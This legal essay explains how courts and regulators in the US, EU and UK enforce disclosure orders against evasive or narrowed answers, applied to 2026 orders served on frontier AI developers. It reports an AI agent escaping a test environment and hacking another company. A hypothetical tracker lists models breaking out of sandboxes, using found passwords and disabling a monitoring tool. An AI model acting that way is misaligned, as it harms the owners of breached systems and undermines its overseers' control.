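# Enforcing Compelled Disclosure Orders Against Evasive or Narrow Answers, and Their Use Against Frontier AI Developers

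## What compelled disclosure is and how an answer can be too narrow

In compelled disclosure, a court or public authority makes a person or company hand over information, such as a name, a contract, ten years of email or a written account of an accident. A compelled disclosure order is any legally binding demand for such information. The litigant, court or authority that wants the information is the requester, and the party that has it and must answer is the holder.

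In 2026 several authorities sent such orders to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They did so partly in response to a July hack of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into the company after escaping from a test environment meant to isolate it.

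A holder can defeat an order without refusing it by giving a narrow answer. The answer arrives on time and in good form, and every line may be true, but it leaves out material that the order covers or that the requester plainly meant to get.

### The kinds of order

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony. The parties' lawyers write and send the requests without needing a judge's signature. These requests include interrogatories (written questions) and requests for production (demands for documents). The other side normally has 30 days to respond under the federal rules, which EDRM, a body for electronic-discovery specialists, reproduces with the drafting committee's notes. A judge gets involved when the two sides disagree about the response.

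An investigative subpoena does not require a pending lawsuit. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office, in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), ordered OpenAI to answer sixteen requests about the July intrusion and others like it. Some weeks later the California Department of Justice announced its own subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition authority, has a variant called the civil investigative demand, or CID. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that a subpoena can require existing documents and oral testimony, whereas a CID can also require the recipient to write reports or answer questions. If the recipient of either one does not comply, the Commission has to ask a federal district court for an order, and the recipient is in contempt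 only if it disobeys that order. The FTC can also issue a "6(b) order", which requires a written report and need not be tied to a particular case. A company that still has not complied thirty days after a notice of default owes a penalty for each further day, though here too the Commission sues in federal court.

The European Commission compels disclosure through requests for information (RFIs), and it can fine a company without going to court first. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand a model provider's documentation and any other information necessary to assess whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The Commission sent its first RFIs under the Act on 29 August 2026, according to a law-firm article on the legal-news site Mondaq. Some concerned safety,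 security and outside evaluation, and the Commission has not named the companies that received them. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

British regulators also issue information notices without a judge's prior approval. An order to identify a wrongdoer, by contrast, comes from a court. A person who has been wronged but does not know by whom asks the judge to make a third party name the wrongdoer.

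A standing duty to report incidents binds a company without a court order or a request from the authority. The law requires the company to send a report when, for example, one of its models causes serious harm or acts outside its permitted environment. But the company is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and if it decides that the event does not, the authority may never know to ask about it.

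### Why the holder starts ahead

Under all these orders, the holder knows what records exist or can find out. It decides whose mailboxes to search and which search terms to use. It then writes the answer, which is usually all the requester sees of the process.

The Alabama subpoena shows how little information a requester may have. The state's lawyers identified the July intrusion by citing OpenAI's own blog post and a technical report from Hugging Face. Four of the sixteen requests quote that blog post or a Reuters story. For events not yet public, the lawyers could only ask about "any other incidents" of certain types and rely on OpenAI to identify them.

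Competition authorities are often better placed to check the answers they receive. The European Commission says in *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018) that officials in merger cases cross-check the merging firms' information with customers and competitors. No customers or competitors observe an AI developer's internal tests. If a model breaks into somebody else's system, the victim may have logs, but if it moves around the developer's own network, probably only the developer has them. Checking is harder still when the developer is abroad. The Commission said it sends requests for information to companies outside the European Economic Area partly because it cannot inspect them on the spot, and OpenAI, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco.

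Even negotiations over the scope of a request depend on the recipient's information. The FTC tells businesses in its guidance that staff routinely narrow or defer requests after talking with the recipient. It asks recipients to bring people who know the records to those talks, and to offer concrete information rather than guesses. Without such people, staff would have trouble telling whether a recipient objects to a search because it is expensive or because it is unwelcome.

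### One demand, one reported incident

In an invented example, an authority orders a developer on 1 October to report "all incidents since 1 January in which a model acted outside its authorised environment". The developer's engineers keep a tracker with twelve entries that an outsider would count as such incidents. In these entries, models reached the open internet from a sealed test, used passwords they had found or, in one case, switched off a monitoring tool on a company server. The developer replies that there was one incident.

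The company could get there, or nearly, through its definitions alone. Its security policy defines an "incident" as confirmed access to a system that belongs to someone else, and anything less as an "anomaly". That definition excludes seven of the twelve entries. In two of the remaining five, an engineer had mistakenly left an outside connection open. The company's lawyers reason that a model is authorised to use any connection available in its environment, so they exclude those two as well, which leaves three.

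The demand has a start date but no end date, so the developer ends its search at 30 June, the date it closed its last internal audit. This excludes an event in August. For the two that remain, it searches the files of three custodians (the employees whose records a company decides to search) for the word "escape". The search misses one event because a research team outside that group handled it and wrote it up as a "containment failure". The developer reports only the other event. A competent lawyer could briefly defend each of these steps, but together they removed eleven of the twelve events.

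The developer could also skip the counting and answer with a public blog post about one of the twelve events, which newspapers have already covered. In *Other Interrogatory Issues*, part of its guidance to lawyers, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida warns that a reference to a single document is not necessarily a full answer to an interrogatory, and that the information in the document, unlike the answer itself, is not ordinarily under oath.

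A developer can also produce the real records but redact parts of them, such as by handing over the tracker with eleven rows blacked out as confidential or unrelated. This may tell the authority more than the blog post would, because the authority can count the redacted rows unless the developer has merged them into a single block. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the claim.

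A claim that the data cannot be searched is harder to judge. The developer might have millions of transcripts of its agents' actions, indexed by test run, with no field recording whether an agent left its environment. It therefore reports only the one event that somebody described in a memo. The claim that the data cannot be searched may be true, or it may be true only of the search tool that the legal department uses, and an outsider would need to know the systems to tell which. The FTC says it expects recipients either to respond completely or to disclose obstacles "quickly and candidly", which at least makes the agency aware of the difficulty.

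A developer can also narrow its answer by claiming privilege, the right to keep certain confidential communications with lawyers from the other side. In the invented case, the developer's general counsel took charge of all such investigations after the first event, so the reports on the other eleven are letters to a lawyer. The developer withholds the letters and, with them, the events. Under US law it should not be able to withhold the events, because privilege covers the communication and not the facts behind it. The Alabama Attorney General's Office tried to limit this tactic by requiring OpenAI to list every document it withholds or redacts, with its date, author, recipients, subject and the ground for the claim. In the invented case, such a list would show that the eleven reports exist and when each was written.

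Last, the developer can choose who signs. Its head of public policy can truthfully write that she is aware of one incident, even if her colleagues know of more. In *Wycoff v. Nichols*, a child was injured while diving at a resort, and the child's lawyers asked the owners to name all persons "known by you" to have witnessed the accident. The owners replied that they did not know who had seen it. They referred to a list of 16 guests, several of whom had indicated that they knew something about what had happened, but did not say which ones. Judge Becker (1963) accepted the answer because "known by you" could reasonably mean the owners' personal knowledge. He added that if the lawyers had asked simply for people with knowledge of the facts, the owners would have had to provide all the information available to them, including what their attorney, investigators and insurer knew.

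The invented demand does not include the words "known by you", so the head of public policy could not rely on that decision. Her position would be even worse in US discovery, where the officer or agent who answers interrogatories for a corporation must supply the information available to the corporation, according to EDRM's *Rule 33*. Alabama's subpoena went a little further by requiring OpenAI, if it does not know an answer, to identify the person or business that does.

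### Four ways to arrive at "one"

All of these replies look much alike to the authority. An answer of "one" may reflect an honest misreading, a lawful objection that the holder has stated openly, a decision to narrow the request without saying so, or a lie. The law treats these differently, mainly because they leave the requester in different positions and involve different degrees of fault.

Suppose a developer sincerely believes that "incident" means a confirmed intrusion. If that reading is reasonable, an American court might respond as Becker did in *Wycoff*, where he refused to compel a better answer but told the plaintiff how to ask again. A holder can only obey an order it can understand, and a requester should not benefit from its own loose drafting. Sincerity may offer less protection in Europe. The law-firm article on Mondaq describes fines under the AI Act for negligent as well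 as intentional breaches, so a careless misreading could lead to a fine.

An openly stated objection is different, even when it narrows the answer just as much. Suppose the developer had written that it took "incident" to mean confirmed access to an outside system, had searched only up to 30 June, and was withholding whatever fell outside those limits. Since December 2015, a party that objects to a document request in a US federal court has had to give specific grounds and say whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. If it objects to part of a request, it must produce the rest. It does not have to list every document it withholds. The drafting committee explained, in a note reproduced by EDRM, that it is enough to state the limits of the search, such as a date range or a set of sources. Lange, an attorney who writes on legal technology, gives an example in which a company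 says it will search from the day contract negotiations began to the day the parties signed.

The law tolerates this because the requester now knows that there is a gap and roughly where it is, and can ask a judge to close it. The judge may well agree with the holder, because some requests are too broad and some questions are not permitted. In EU competition cases, for instance, the Commission may not compel a company to give answers that might amount to admitting an infringement, although it may demand existing documents that prove one.

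Silent narrowing applies the same limits without disclosing them. The 2015 committee was concerned with a similar practice, in which parties recited several objections, produced some documents anyway, and left the other side guessing whether anything was missing. The practice continued after the amendment. Fifteen months later Judge Peck, a federal judge in New York, issued "a discovery wake-up call" to lawyers who were still copying objections from old templates, as Reed Smith recounted in *No More General Objections* (2017). The American Bar Association lists rulings from 2017 and 2018 in which courts overruled objections that broke the new rule. Under Rule 37 of the same federal rules, courts treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. A silently narrowed answer may contain nothing false, but it denies the requester the chance to contest the limits. If the developer in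 the invented example had disclosed its limits, from the definition of "incident" to the three custodians, the requester could have challenged each one before a judge.

On paper, European law has a gap for incomplete answers. In competition cases, the Commission can send a "simple" request, which a company may ignore, or adopt a formal decision, which it must answer. A company that chooses to answer a simple request risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading reply, but the rule does not mention incomplete ones. The AI Act has a similar split for some AI systems, though Article 91, which covers the models themselves, includes incomplete answers. Under a simple request, the risk of a fine could therefore depend heavily on phrasing. If there were twelve incidents, "there was one incident" is probably misleading, while "we can report the following incident" may not be.

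The simplest case is a false answer, as when someone who has read the tracker and knows of other incidents writes that there was only one. The law punishes this even where the holder was free to say nothing, as with the simple request, because the requester will act on a false answer. If the holder had stayed silent, the requester would at least know that it lacked the information.

An oath can turn a silently narrowed answer into a false statement. When the US Justice Department issues a civil investigative demand in an antitrust case, *United States Code · Title 15* requires someone who knows how the company gathered the documents to swear that it has produced all the required documents it possesses or controls. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI included an affidavit of compliance for the people who compile the company's response. Someone who signs such a certificate after searching only three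 mailboxes for one word must either disclose that limit or swear to something doubtful. Whether the statement is also a lie depends on what the signer knew about the other mailboxes, which the authority cannot tell from the certificate alone.

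## How courts and regulators move from a narrow answer to a sanction

In the United States, a requester that suspects a narrow answer normally has to persuade a judge twice, first to order a fuller answer and then to punish the holder for disobeying that order. The European Commission and some British regulators can fine the holder themselves, and a holder that disagrees can challenge the fine in court afterwards.

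### Lawsuits in US federal courts

A party that wants a fuller answer must try to get it from the other side before filing a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order disclosure. Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, set out in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 37*, requires the motion to include a certification that the party made this attempt in good faith. The rule sets no time limit on these talks, so an opponent that keeps promising more documents can stall for weeks or months. A party that files before trying to talk cannot recover the cost of its motion.

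Rule 37(a)(4) treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer, which largely defeats the holder's obvious defence to the motion, that it did answer. The requester still has to explain what is wrong with the answer, which can be awkward if the holder sent very little without objecting. In *Discovery Remedies*, a table of remedies, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida asks lawyers what they want the judge to do when there is no objection to overrule. For the complaint that the other side "didn't look hard enough", the court recommends challenging the signature on the response, because under Rule 26(g) the signer vouches that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry. If that was untrue, the judge can sanction the signer, the party or both, unless they had substantial justification.

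If the judge grants the motion, or the holder hands over the material after the requester has filed it, the holder, its lawyer or both must normally pay the requester's costs for the motion, including lawyers' fees. They do not have to pay if the holder's position was "substantially justified" or if payment would be unjust. A requester that loses must normally pay the holder's costs, subject to a similar exception. If each side wins in part, the judge may divide the costs. Having to pay the holder's costs is a real risk for a requester who cannot see the records and is partly guessing what they contain.

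Rule 37(a)(4) applies only "for purposes of this subdivision (a)", which covers motions to compel. This limit favours narrow answers over silence. Rule 37(d) lets a judge impose heavy sanctions straight away on a party that serves no answers or objections. If the party serves a narrow answer, the requester normally has to obtain an order and wait for the party to break it before seeking such sanctions.

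Rule 37(c) partly avoids this problem. A party that fails to make certain automatic disclosures, or to correct an earlier answer when the rules require it, may not use the missing information as evidence unless the failure was justified or harmless. This penalizes a company that was saving a helpful document for trial, but not one that is hiding its own accident reports, which it never wanted to use. In such cases the judge can also tell the jury about the failure or impose most of the sanctions available for violating a court order.

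Rule 37(b) contains the full list of those sanctions. When a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge may:

- treat specified facts as established, in the way the other side claims them;
- stop the party from supporting or opposing certain claims or defences, or from introducing certain evidence;
- strike out all or part of its pleadings (the formal statements of its case);
- halt the case until it obeys;
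- dismiss the case, if the disobedient party brought it;
- enter a default judgment, which means that the party loses without a trial;
- hold it in contempt of court, which has its own standard of proof.

The judge must also make the party, its lawyer or both pay the expenses that the disobedience caused, again unless they had a good excuse. Other tribunals may have fewer sanctions available. Judges in US Labor Department hearings apply the same rule about evasive answers, but the sanctions listed in eCFR's *Failure to make disclosures or to cooperate in discovery; sanctions* end with a default decision and include neither contempt nor payment of the other side's expenses.

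Treating facts as established could be especially useful against a developer that has concealed an incident. Suppose a developer's model breaks into a company's servers, the company sues, and the developer disobeys an order to produce its tracker of similar events. The judge could treat it as established that the developer knew models could get out of its test environment. However, the company would have to propose that fact, which it could do only if it already suspected it.

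#### When the data no longer exists

A separate rule, 37(e), covers lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the data because of a current or expected lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information before drawing an adverse inference (presuming that the lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it), telling the jury that it may or must do so, or ending the case in the other side's favour.

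An earlier draft of the rule allowed the jury instruction if the party's actions had caused substantial prejudice and were "willful or in bad faith" (Allman, 2024). In February 2014 the drafting subcommittee discussed an approach from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that focused on a specific intent to deprive the opponent of evidence, and the final rule has similar wording. The change matters for automatic deletion. If a developer's test platform erases transcripts after 30 days and nobody switches this off when a lawsuit starts, the failure may be gross carelessness. An adverse inference is available only if the requester shows that somebody let the deletion run to keep the transcripts from the requester.

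#### From a personnel file to a default judgment

Judge Dugan used much of this procedure in a single dispute, *Mueller et al v. City of East St. Louis, Illinois et al*. Nicholas Mueller had been the city's assistant police chief, and his wife Shonte had been a commissioner of its housing authority. They sued the city, its manager Robert Betts and others, claiming they had lost their posts for whistleblowing.

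The city's answers were due on 6 March 2025. After two agreed extensions, it produced Nicholas Mueller's personnel file and a blanket objection to every request that concerned Shonte. Its lawyer disclosed that nobody had reviewed or collected any emails. The couple moved to compel on 25 April. The city replied that they were merely dissatisfied with the answers, and that if they thought the answers were false, they should ask the city to admit the true facts instead. Dugan disagreed, and on 12 May he found most of the responses baseless, evasive, incomplete or non-responsive. He gave the city 14 days to produce more and told it to describe how it had searched.

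It produced almost nothing, and the dispute did not return to the judge until January 2026. By then Betts had testified that he had never searched his email or phone for relevant messages and that nobody had asked him to. The couple and the housing authority had also produced relevant communications, so the city could hardly claim that none existed.

Dugan's second order, of 10 February, was much more specific. It gave the city and Betts seven days to produce Nicholas Mueller's pay records and ten days to search again for emails and texts. They then had to file sworn declarations about the search. According to eDiscovery Today's *Coercive Sanctions Ordered by Court* (2026), these had to identify the custodians, devices and accounts, date ranges and search methods. The developer in the earlier example reduced its twelve incidents to one through its choices on these matters, and a sworn account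 would have exposed nearly all of those choices.

The order also included $3,074.50 in fees, for 4.3 hours of the couple's lawyers' time, and a fine of $100 for each business day of non-compliance. Dugan described the fine, which would stop when the defendants complied, as "modest, non-punitive". If they still failed to comply, they would have to pay an outside specialist to copy their devices and email accounts. The couple had wanted Dugan to order the copying immediately, but Dugan gave the defendants one more chance.

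The defendants did nothing for almost a month. On 6 March the couple asked for a default judgment, and three days later Dugan ordered the defendants to explain why he should not grant it. They paid the fees and produced some pay stubs from 2023 only after that order. They also explained that a contractor had purged the earlier payroll records and that a separate fund held the pension records. Dugan answered that they could have discovered this long before. On 6 April 2026 he entered default judgment against the city and Betts on every claim, leaving the amount of damages for later. He also ordered that their devices be copied and added $7,771.50 in fees. The daily fine had reached $3,100, and in his view the city had shown that it would rather accept the fine than comply.

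The couple got this result thirteen months after the original deadline and nearly eleven months after the first order. Dugan had to find that wilfulness, bad faith or fault was more likely than not. He also considered the harm to the couple, whether lesser sanctions had failed, and whether a default was proportionate.

Few requesters will have evidence this good. A large developer's lawyers would probably have done some search, produced several thousand pages and prepared a witness who could describe the search. The Muellers won against the city before seeing its emails. A judgment is a decent substitute for the emails if the requester wants damages, but a regulator would not learn from it how a model escaped from a test.

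### Investigations by US authorities

While an authority is still investigating, its main threat is contempt, which it has to ask a court to impose. It can't win a default judgment because there is no lawsuit yet.

The FTC's civil investigative demand (CID) at least makes it hard for a company to withhold information without saying so. *15 U.S.C. § 57b–1* requires a sworn certificate that the documents are complete, much like the one in the Justice Department's antitrust demands. For written questions, the person responsible for answering swears that the company has submitted all the requested information it has or knows. A company that objects to a question must give its reasons in place of an answer. The FTC must state what conduct it is investigating and under which law, and describe the documents it wants precisely enough for the recipient to identify them.

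A recipient that objects to the demand as a whole can file a petition to limit or quash it, normally within 20 days or before the answer is due, whichever comes first. The petition must include all the recipient's legal and factual objections in no more than 5,000 words, according to LegalFix's *Petitions to limit or quash Commission compulsory process*. It goes to the Commission, which also issued the demand. While the petition is pending, the deadline is paused only for the parts the recipient has challenged.

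Such petitions rarely succeed, according to the National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections*, and they usually become public even when the investigation would otherwise have stayed confidential. Yet a recipient that does not file one may be unable to raise its arguments when the FTC later goes to court. A recipient is also unlikely to get an early ruling from a judge. In the *Federal Trade Commission's Opposition to Fully Accountable, LLC's Petition to Enforce* (2019), the FTC argued that a recipient may not challenge a demand in court until the agency seeks to enforce it, citing the Supreme Court and most federal appeals courts.

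The same investigation shows how long the stages can take. The exhibits to the FTC's (2019) enforcement petition include a demand dated 10 September 2018, petitions to quash dated 5 October, and the Commission's refusal 45 days later, on 19 November. The FTC went to court on 4 February 2019, 77 days after the refusal and 147 days after the demand. The FTC had already tried to speed up its rulings on such petitions. The Federal Register's *Rules of Practice* (2012) describes plans to abolish a two-step process for resolving them and to set tighter deadlines for the Commission.

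The agency can also move faster. It served a civil investigative demand (CID) on a payments company, Complete Merchant Solutions, on 5 November 2019 and petitioned a court 48 days later, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Report & Recommendation Regarding Petition to Enforce Civil Investigative Demand*. But in that case a magistrate judge wrote a recommendation for the district judge, which added a stage before an order. The recipient can then appeal, and the CID statute sets no daily penalty for an incomplete answer in the meantime.

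#### What the court examines

When an authority asks a court to enforce its demand, the court applies a test from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which Chief Justice Gibson restated for California in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The authority must have the power to conduct the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The authority does not have to show that anyone broke the law. Like a grand jury, it can investigate on suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nothing is wrong. Gibson added that neither a corporation nor the employee who keeps its records can withhold them on the ground that they might be incriminating.

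In practice, courts interpret relevance broadly. When the FTC investigated the maker of Trojan condoms, the company argued that the inquiry did not extend to its toothpaste, cat litter and detergents. According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the district court enforced the demand for information about those products where it appeared in the same documents as information about condoms. It found the material "reasonably relevant" and the burden acceptable. A court could likewise order a developer to disclose rows of an incident tracker that the developer had blacked out as unrelated.

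All of this concerns the demand, though, and a court can find that the authority was entitled to ask without learning whether the answer was complete. This hardly matters when a company has refused outright, because its failure is plain from the file. But if the company has sent ten thousand pages and sworn that they are everything, the authority has to show that something is missing before there is any non-compliance to correct. After the court issues its order, the company can send another thousand pages, and the two sides must argue about completeness again, this time to settle whether the company is in contempt.

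#### California's version

The process is similar for a subpoena from the California Attorney General, under sections 11180 to 11188 of the state's Government Code. The head of a state department can investigate any matter within the department's jurisdiction and subpoena documents and testimony for that purpose. The court held in Gibson that no formal hearing need be under way.

A recipient that objects has to state its objection, but it does not have to file anything in court. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11187*, a court rules on the objection's validity only if the department head brings a proceeding to compel compliance. If the state petitions the superior court, the judge orders the recipient to appear and explain itself. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11188*, if the department issued the subpoena properly, the judge must then order the recipient to comply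 and to answer any written questions "without objection". Disobeying that order is contempt.

These steps can happen quickly. In *Brovelli*, the Attorney General's office issued a subpoena to Rocklite, a maker of concrete blocks, on 14 December 1960. Six days later, a court ordered the company to explain why it had not complied, and on 4 January 1961 it ordered the company to produce the documents. When Rocklite still did not comply, the court fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers, including the president and two vice presidents, to jail until the company produced them.

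But the California Supreme Court annulled the contempt order that August because the state had not delivered its papers properly. The state had given the subpoena and the order to explain to a sales manager, and the order to produce to an office manager, all without a notice that the law required. Rocklite had never properly come under the court's authority, so it had not disobeyed a valid order.

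California's sections have no equivalent of Rule 37(a)(4). They apply to a witness who "refuses" to answer or produce, and the department's petition must state that the witness "failed and refused". The state could argue that a company that holds back half the documents has refused to produce that half. But a company that narrowed its answer without saying so would reply that it refused nothing and produced what it understood the subpoena to cover, and the state would have to show a refusal before the judge could correct it.

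### Requests from the European Commission

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sends information requests to model providers under Article 91 of the AI Act. If a provider ignores a request or gives a deficient reply, the Commission can move straight to a fine under Article 101. It must show that the provider was at least negligent, and the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

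According to Mondaq, the split between simple requests and requests by decision in the Act, as amended in 2026, applies to the AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises under Article 75(1), and not to the model requests discussed above. An AI system here means a product built on a model. The AI Office supervises such a product if the same company or group made both the product and the model, or if the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine designated by the EU. It can use either kind of request for these products, but a company can be fined for an incomplete reply only if the AI Office made the request by decision.

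A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model may therefore face both sets of rules. A question about the model's safety testing would fall under Article 91, and the developer would have to answer it fully. If the AI Office asked a similar question about the chatbot by simple request, the developer could decline to reply. Officials who want a complete answer would presumably ask about the model, or issue a decision instead of a simple request.

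Mondaq's account of the penalties mentions only one-off fines, not periodic penalties that grow with each day the provider fails to answer. Delay could still increase the fine, since its size depends partly on how long the breach lasts, but the provider would not know how much another week would add. Dugan's defendants did know, and the daily penalty still did not secure compliance, though this may be more because the amount was only $100 a day than because daily penalties don't work.

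The Commission has no usual delay to report yet, because its powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026 and its first requests followed 27 days later. If the answers are inadequate, it can also evaluate the model under Article 92. Companies that build products on another company's model may supply some of the facts, because they have a right to complain about the model's provider, and a well-supported complaint can be the basis for a new request.

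### Information notices in the United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces British consumer and competition law. Since 2025, it has been able to fine companies directly in consumer cases, including for ignoring an information notice. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can also fine companies directly over its own notices.

*CMA Issues First Fine Under New Direct Consumer Enforcement Powers* (Weaver, 2026) describes the CMA's first use of the new power, against Euro Car Parks. Over three months the company ignored seven attempts to get a response, including emails to its directors, registered post and a delivery by hand. It began to cooperate after the CMA sent a provisional notice that it intended to impose a fine. The CMA still fined the company, but decided against adding daily penalties because it had cooperated. The CMA had wanted the information only to decide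 whether to open a case, and nobody had accused the company of breaking consumer law.

Euro Car Parks said that the CMA had written to a director who was not involved in running the business, and that some of its staff had taken the letters for a scam, partly because of an exclamation mark and a friendly "many thanks". The CMA rejected both excuses and called the company's conduct reckless. Rocklite had escaped punishment in California with an argument similar to the one about the director, but it was arguing before a court, while Euro Car Parks first had to persuade the authority that was proposing to fine it. The company has appealed to the High Court. It also tried and failed to get an injunction to stop the CMA from naming it.

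This precedent is of limited use for narrow answers, because Euro Car Parks did not reply at all, and the CMA could see that without knowing anything about the company's records. Had the company sent half of what the notice specified, the CMA would presumably have treated the rest as missing, but it would first have had to discover that the answer was incomplete. The table shows how far toward a sanction each route takes a requester who can prove that an answer is incomplete.

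| Route | Who decides | What triggers a penalty | Is an incomplete answer enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lawsuit | The judge in the case | Losing a motion to compel leads to costs; disobeying an order opens the full Rule 37(b) list | Usually for costs; generally not for the heavier sanctions |
| FTC civil investigative demand | A federal district judge, after the FTC petitions | Disobeying the court's final order | No |
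| California investigative subpoena | A superior court judge, after the department head petitions | Disobeying the court's order to comply | No |
| EU request to a model provider (Article 91) | The European Commission | No reply, or an incorrect, incomplete or misleading one | Yes, if intentional or negligent |
| EU simple request about certain AI systems | The European Commission | An incorrect or misleading reply | No, unless the omission makes the reply misleading |
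| EU request by decision about the same systems | The European Commission | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply | Yes, if intentional or negligent |
| UK information notice from the CMA | The CMA, with an appeal to the High Court | Failing to provide the specified information without a reasonable excuse | Probably, but the first fine punished a company that had not answered at all |

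## The view that the requester must prove the answer incomplete

Every sanction in that table requires someone to show that the answer is incomplete. In US lawsuits the requester must show this, and many judges and lawyers think it should stay that way. Without claiming that companies always search honestly, they argue that only the holder can run the search sensibly, and that an opponent's suspicion is a poor reason to start a second investigation into how the holder searched.

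### Why courts leave the search to the holder

Courts often cite the sixth principle in The Sedona Conference's *The Sedona Principles, Third Edition* (2018), which holds that the party answering a request is "best situated" to choose how to preserve, search and produce its own electronic records. Choosing well requires knowing which employees create which records and where they end up. The company can ask the employees and the people who run its systems, but a judge or an opponent rarely can. Judge Nan Nolan told lawyers at a 2012 hearing that she believed in the principle because the people who produce the documents "know their people, they know their material", and because they do the work and pay for it.

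An AI developer could make this argument with some force. Suppose an authority insists on a search of chat transcripts for signs that an agent left its test environment. The developer's engineers may know that the transcripts rarely show this and that network logs kept by another team nearly always do, in which case the authority, as an outsider, has picked the wrong system to search.

Sedona bases its rule against "discovery on discovery" on the same principle. The term means asking how the other side searched rather than about the dispute itself. Unless the parties agree to it, Sedona would allow it only where the requester has "specific, tangible, evidence-based indicia" of a material failure. Without this limit, every document production could start a second dispute about the production, with its own requests and witnesses.

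Companies make the same argument when they face such requests. In *Taylor v. Google*, the plaintiffs wanted to know how Google had handled its employees' chat messages. According to EDRM's *Google Avoids Discovery on Discovery Based on Insufficient Foundation for Request*, Google objected to "unreasonably broad demands" from opponents who had not shown that any relevant evidence was missing, or even that a particular employee had used chat to discuss anything relevant. This objection seems circular, since the plaintiffs were asking about the chats partly to find that out. But Google added that they could have asked its employees in depositions (sworn interviews before trial) and had made no real attempt to do so. EDRM's commentator thought this failure was almost enough on its own to decide the matter.

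Sedona's reasoning is weakest where it moves from who should search to who should judge the search. A company that knows its own systems is well placed to find the records, but for the same reason it may be the only one that knows what it left out. Sedona answers that the holder risks sanctions if its methods fall short, but that risk is small if nobody can detect the failure. Sedona does advise the holder to consider information from a requester who knows its systems well, perhaps through a former employee. It also says that a company can't defend poor search terms by complaining that its opponent refused to suggest better ones.

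### What counts as evidence of a gap

Federal courts start by assuming that the holder has met its discovery obligations. *Meta-Discovery*, by the Texas federal judges Rodriguez and Horan (2018), connects this assumption to the lawyer's signature under Rule 26(g). The signature may be a weaker assurance than it seems, because the lawyer can rely on what the client says when doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. Still, the requester has to show that the answer is inadequate. A federal court wrote in *Hubbard v. Potter* (2008), quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins (2020), that "[s]peculation that there is more will not suffice".

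Finding one missing document may not be enough either, because the standard is a reasonable search. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Defense of Process* adds that the process need not be perfect "or even the best available". The table shows what requesters could prove, and the result, in six cases that Rodriguez and Horan discuss.

| Case | What the requester could show | What the court did |
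|---|---|---|
| *Memry v. Kentucky Oil Technology* (2007) | Two emails were missing from a production of thousands of documents | Refused a forensic examination of computers |
| *A.M. Castle v. Byrne* (2015) | Only scepticism; the defendants had hired an independent firm to search for hundreds of the plaintiff's own terms | Refused access to the devices |
| *Venator v. Interstate Resources* (2016) | A human resources manager ran the searches without fully understanding the computer systems | Awarded costs, but refused an on-site inspection |
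| *Wallace v. Tesoro* (2016) | The company had produced nothing on the central issue and had used a filter almost certain to miss it | Ordered a fuller answer |
| *Fleming v. Escort* (2014) | The company had produced almost no email, in a case about more than 15 years of events | Ordered the company to explain its search |
| *Procaps* (2014) | Executives selected their own records, and the company searched email for a single term | Ordered a forensic examination |

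The requesters who succeeded had either testimony that the search was careless or evidence that too many documents were missing for the answer to be plausible. A gap in dates can also show that an answer is incomplete. If a developer's safety team wrote a report every week but the production includes none from June through August, a judge will probably want an explanation.

A document that mentions another document is usually better still. If an engineer's email refers to "the attached incident report" and the report is not in the production, the requester can name the missing document. One federal court in Texas called it only a "modest burden" for the requester to use the documents it already has to support a reasonable deduction that others exist or once existed.

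Other courts have demanded far more of the requester. In *In re Shipman*, Jamie Shelton sued her former business partner, Marion Shipman, who testified that he had produced all his financial records. He said some of his data had been on a computer that crashed in 2012. A few days later, he reported that his son had found files from the old computer in a backup folder, and Shipman's lawyer handed them over. The trial judge ordered Shipman to submit his computers, and every storage device he had used since 2000, for forensic examination.

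The Texas Supreme Court overturned that order in 2018. It said the late discovery created "only more skepticism, not evidence of default". Shipman had sworn that he had now produced everything, more than 6,000 pages, and Shelton had not shown that Shipman was incapable of searching a computer. The court also worried that making people surrender their computers after they hand over documents they found late would discourage others from disclosing such documents.

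That argument is good for a man who came forward but much weaker for a company whose opponent discovers the gap. Under an earlier Texas decision that the court applied in *Shipman*, a requester seeking deleted emails must explain how the other side stores its data and why a search would recover them. An outsider can seldom do this without the access it is asking for. Rodriguez and Horan warn that so high a standard "may only encourage discovery abuse". They would require the requester to show a material deficiency, but not bad faith, and would then weigh the cost of further inquiry against its likely value.

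Federal courts still refuse many of these requests. In 2023, Judge Harjani in Illinois accepted that Rule 26(g) can permit discovery on discovery, but denied it to LKQ, a company in a patent dispute with Kia over car parts. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Not Warranted, Court Rules* (2023), he found no "specific and tangible evidence of a material discovery failure".

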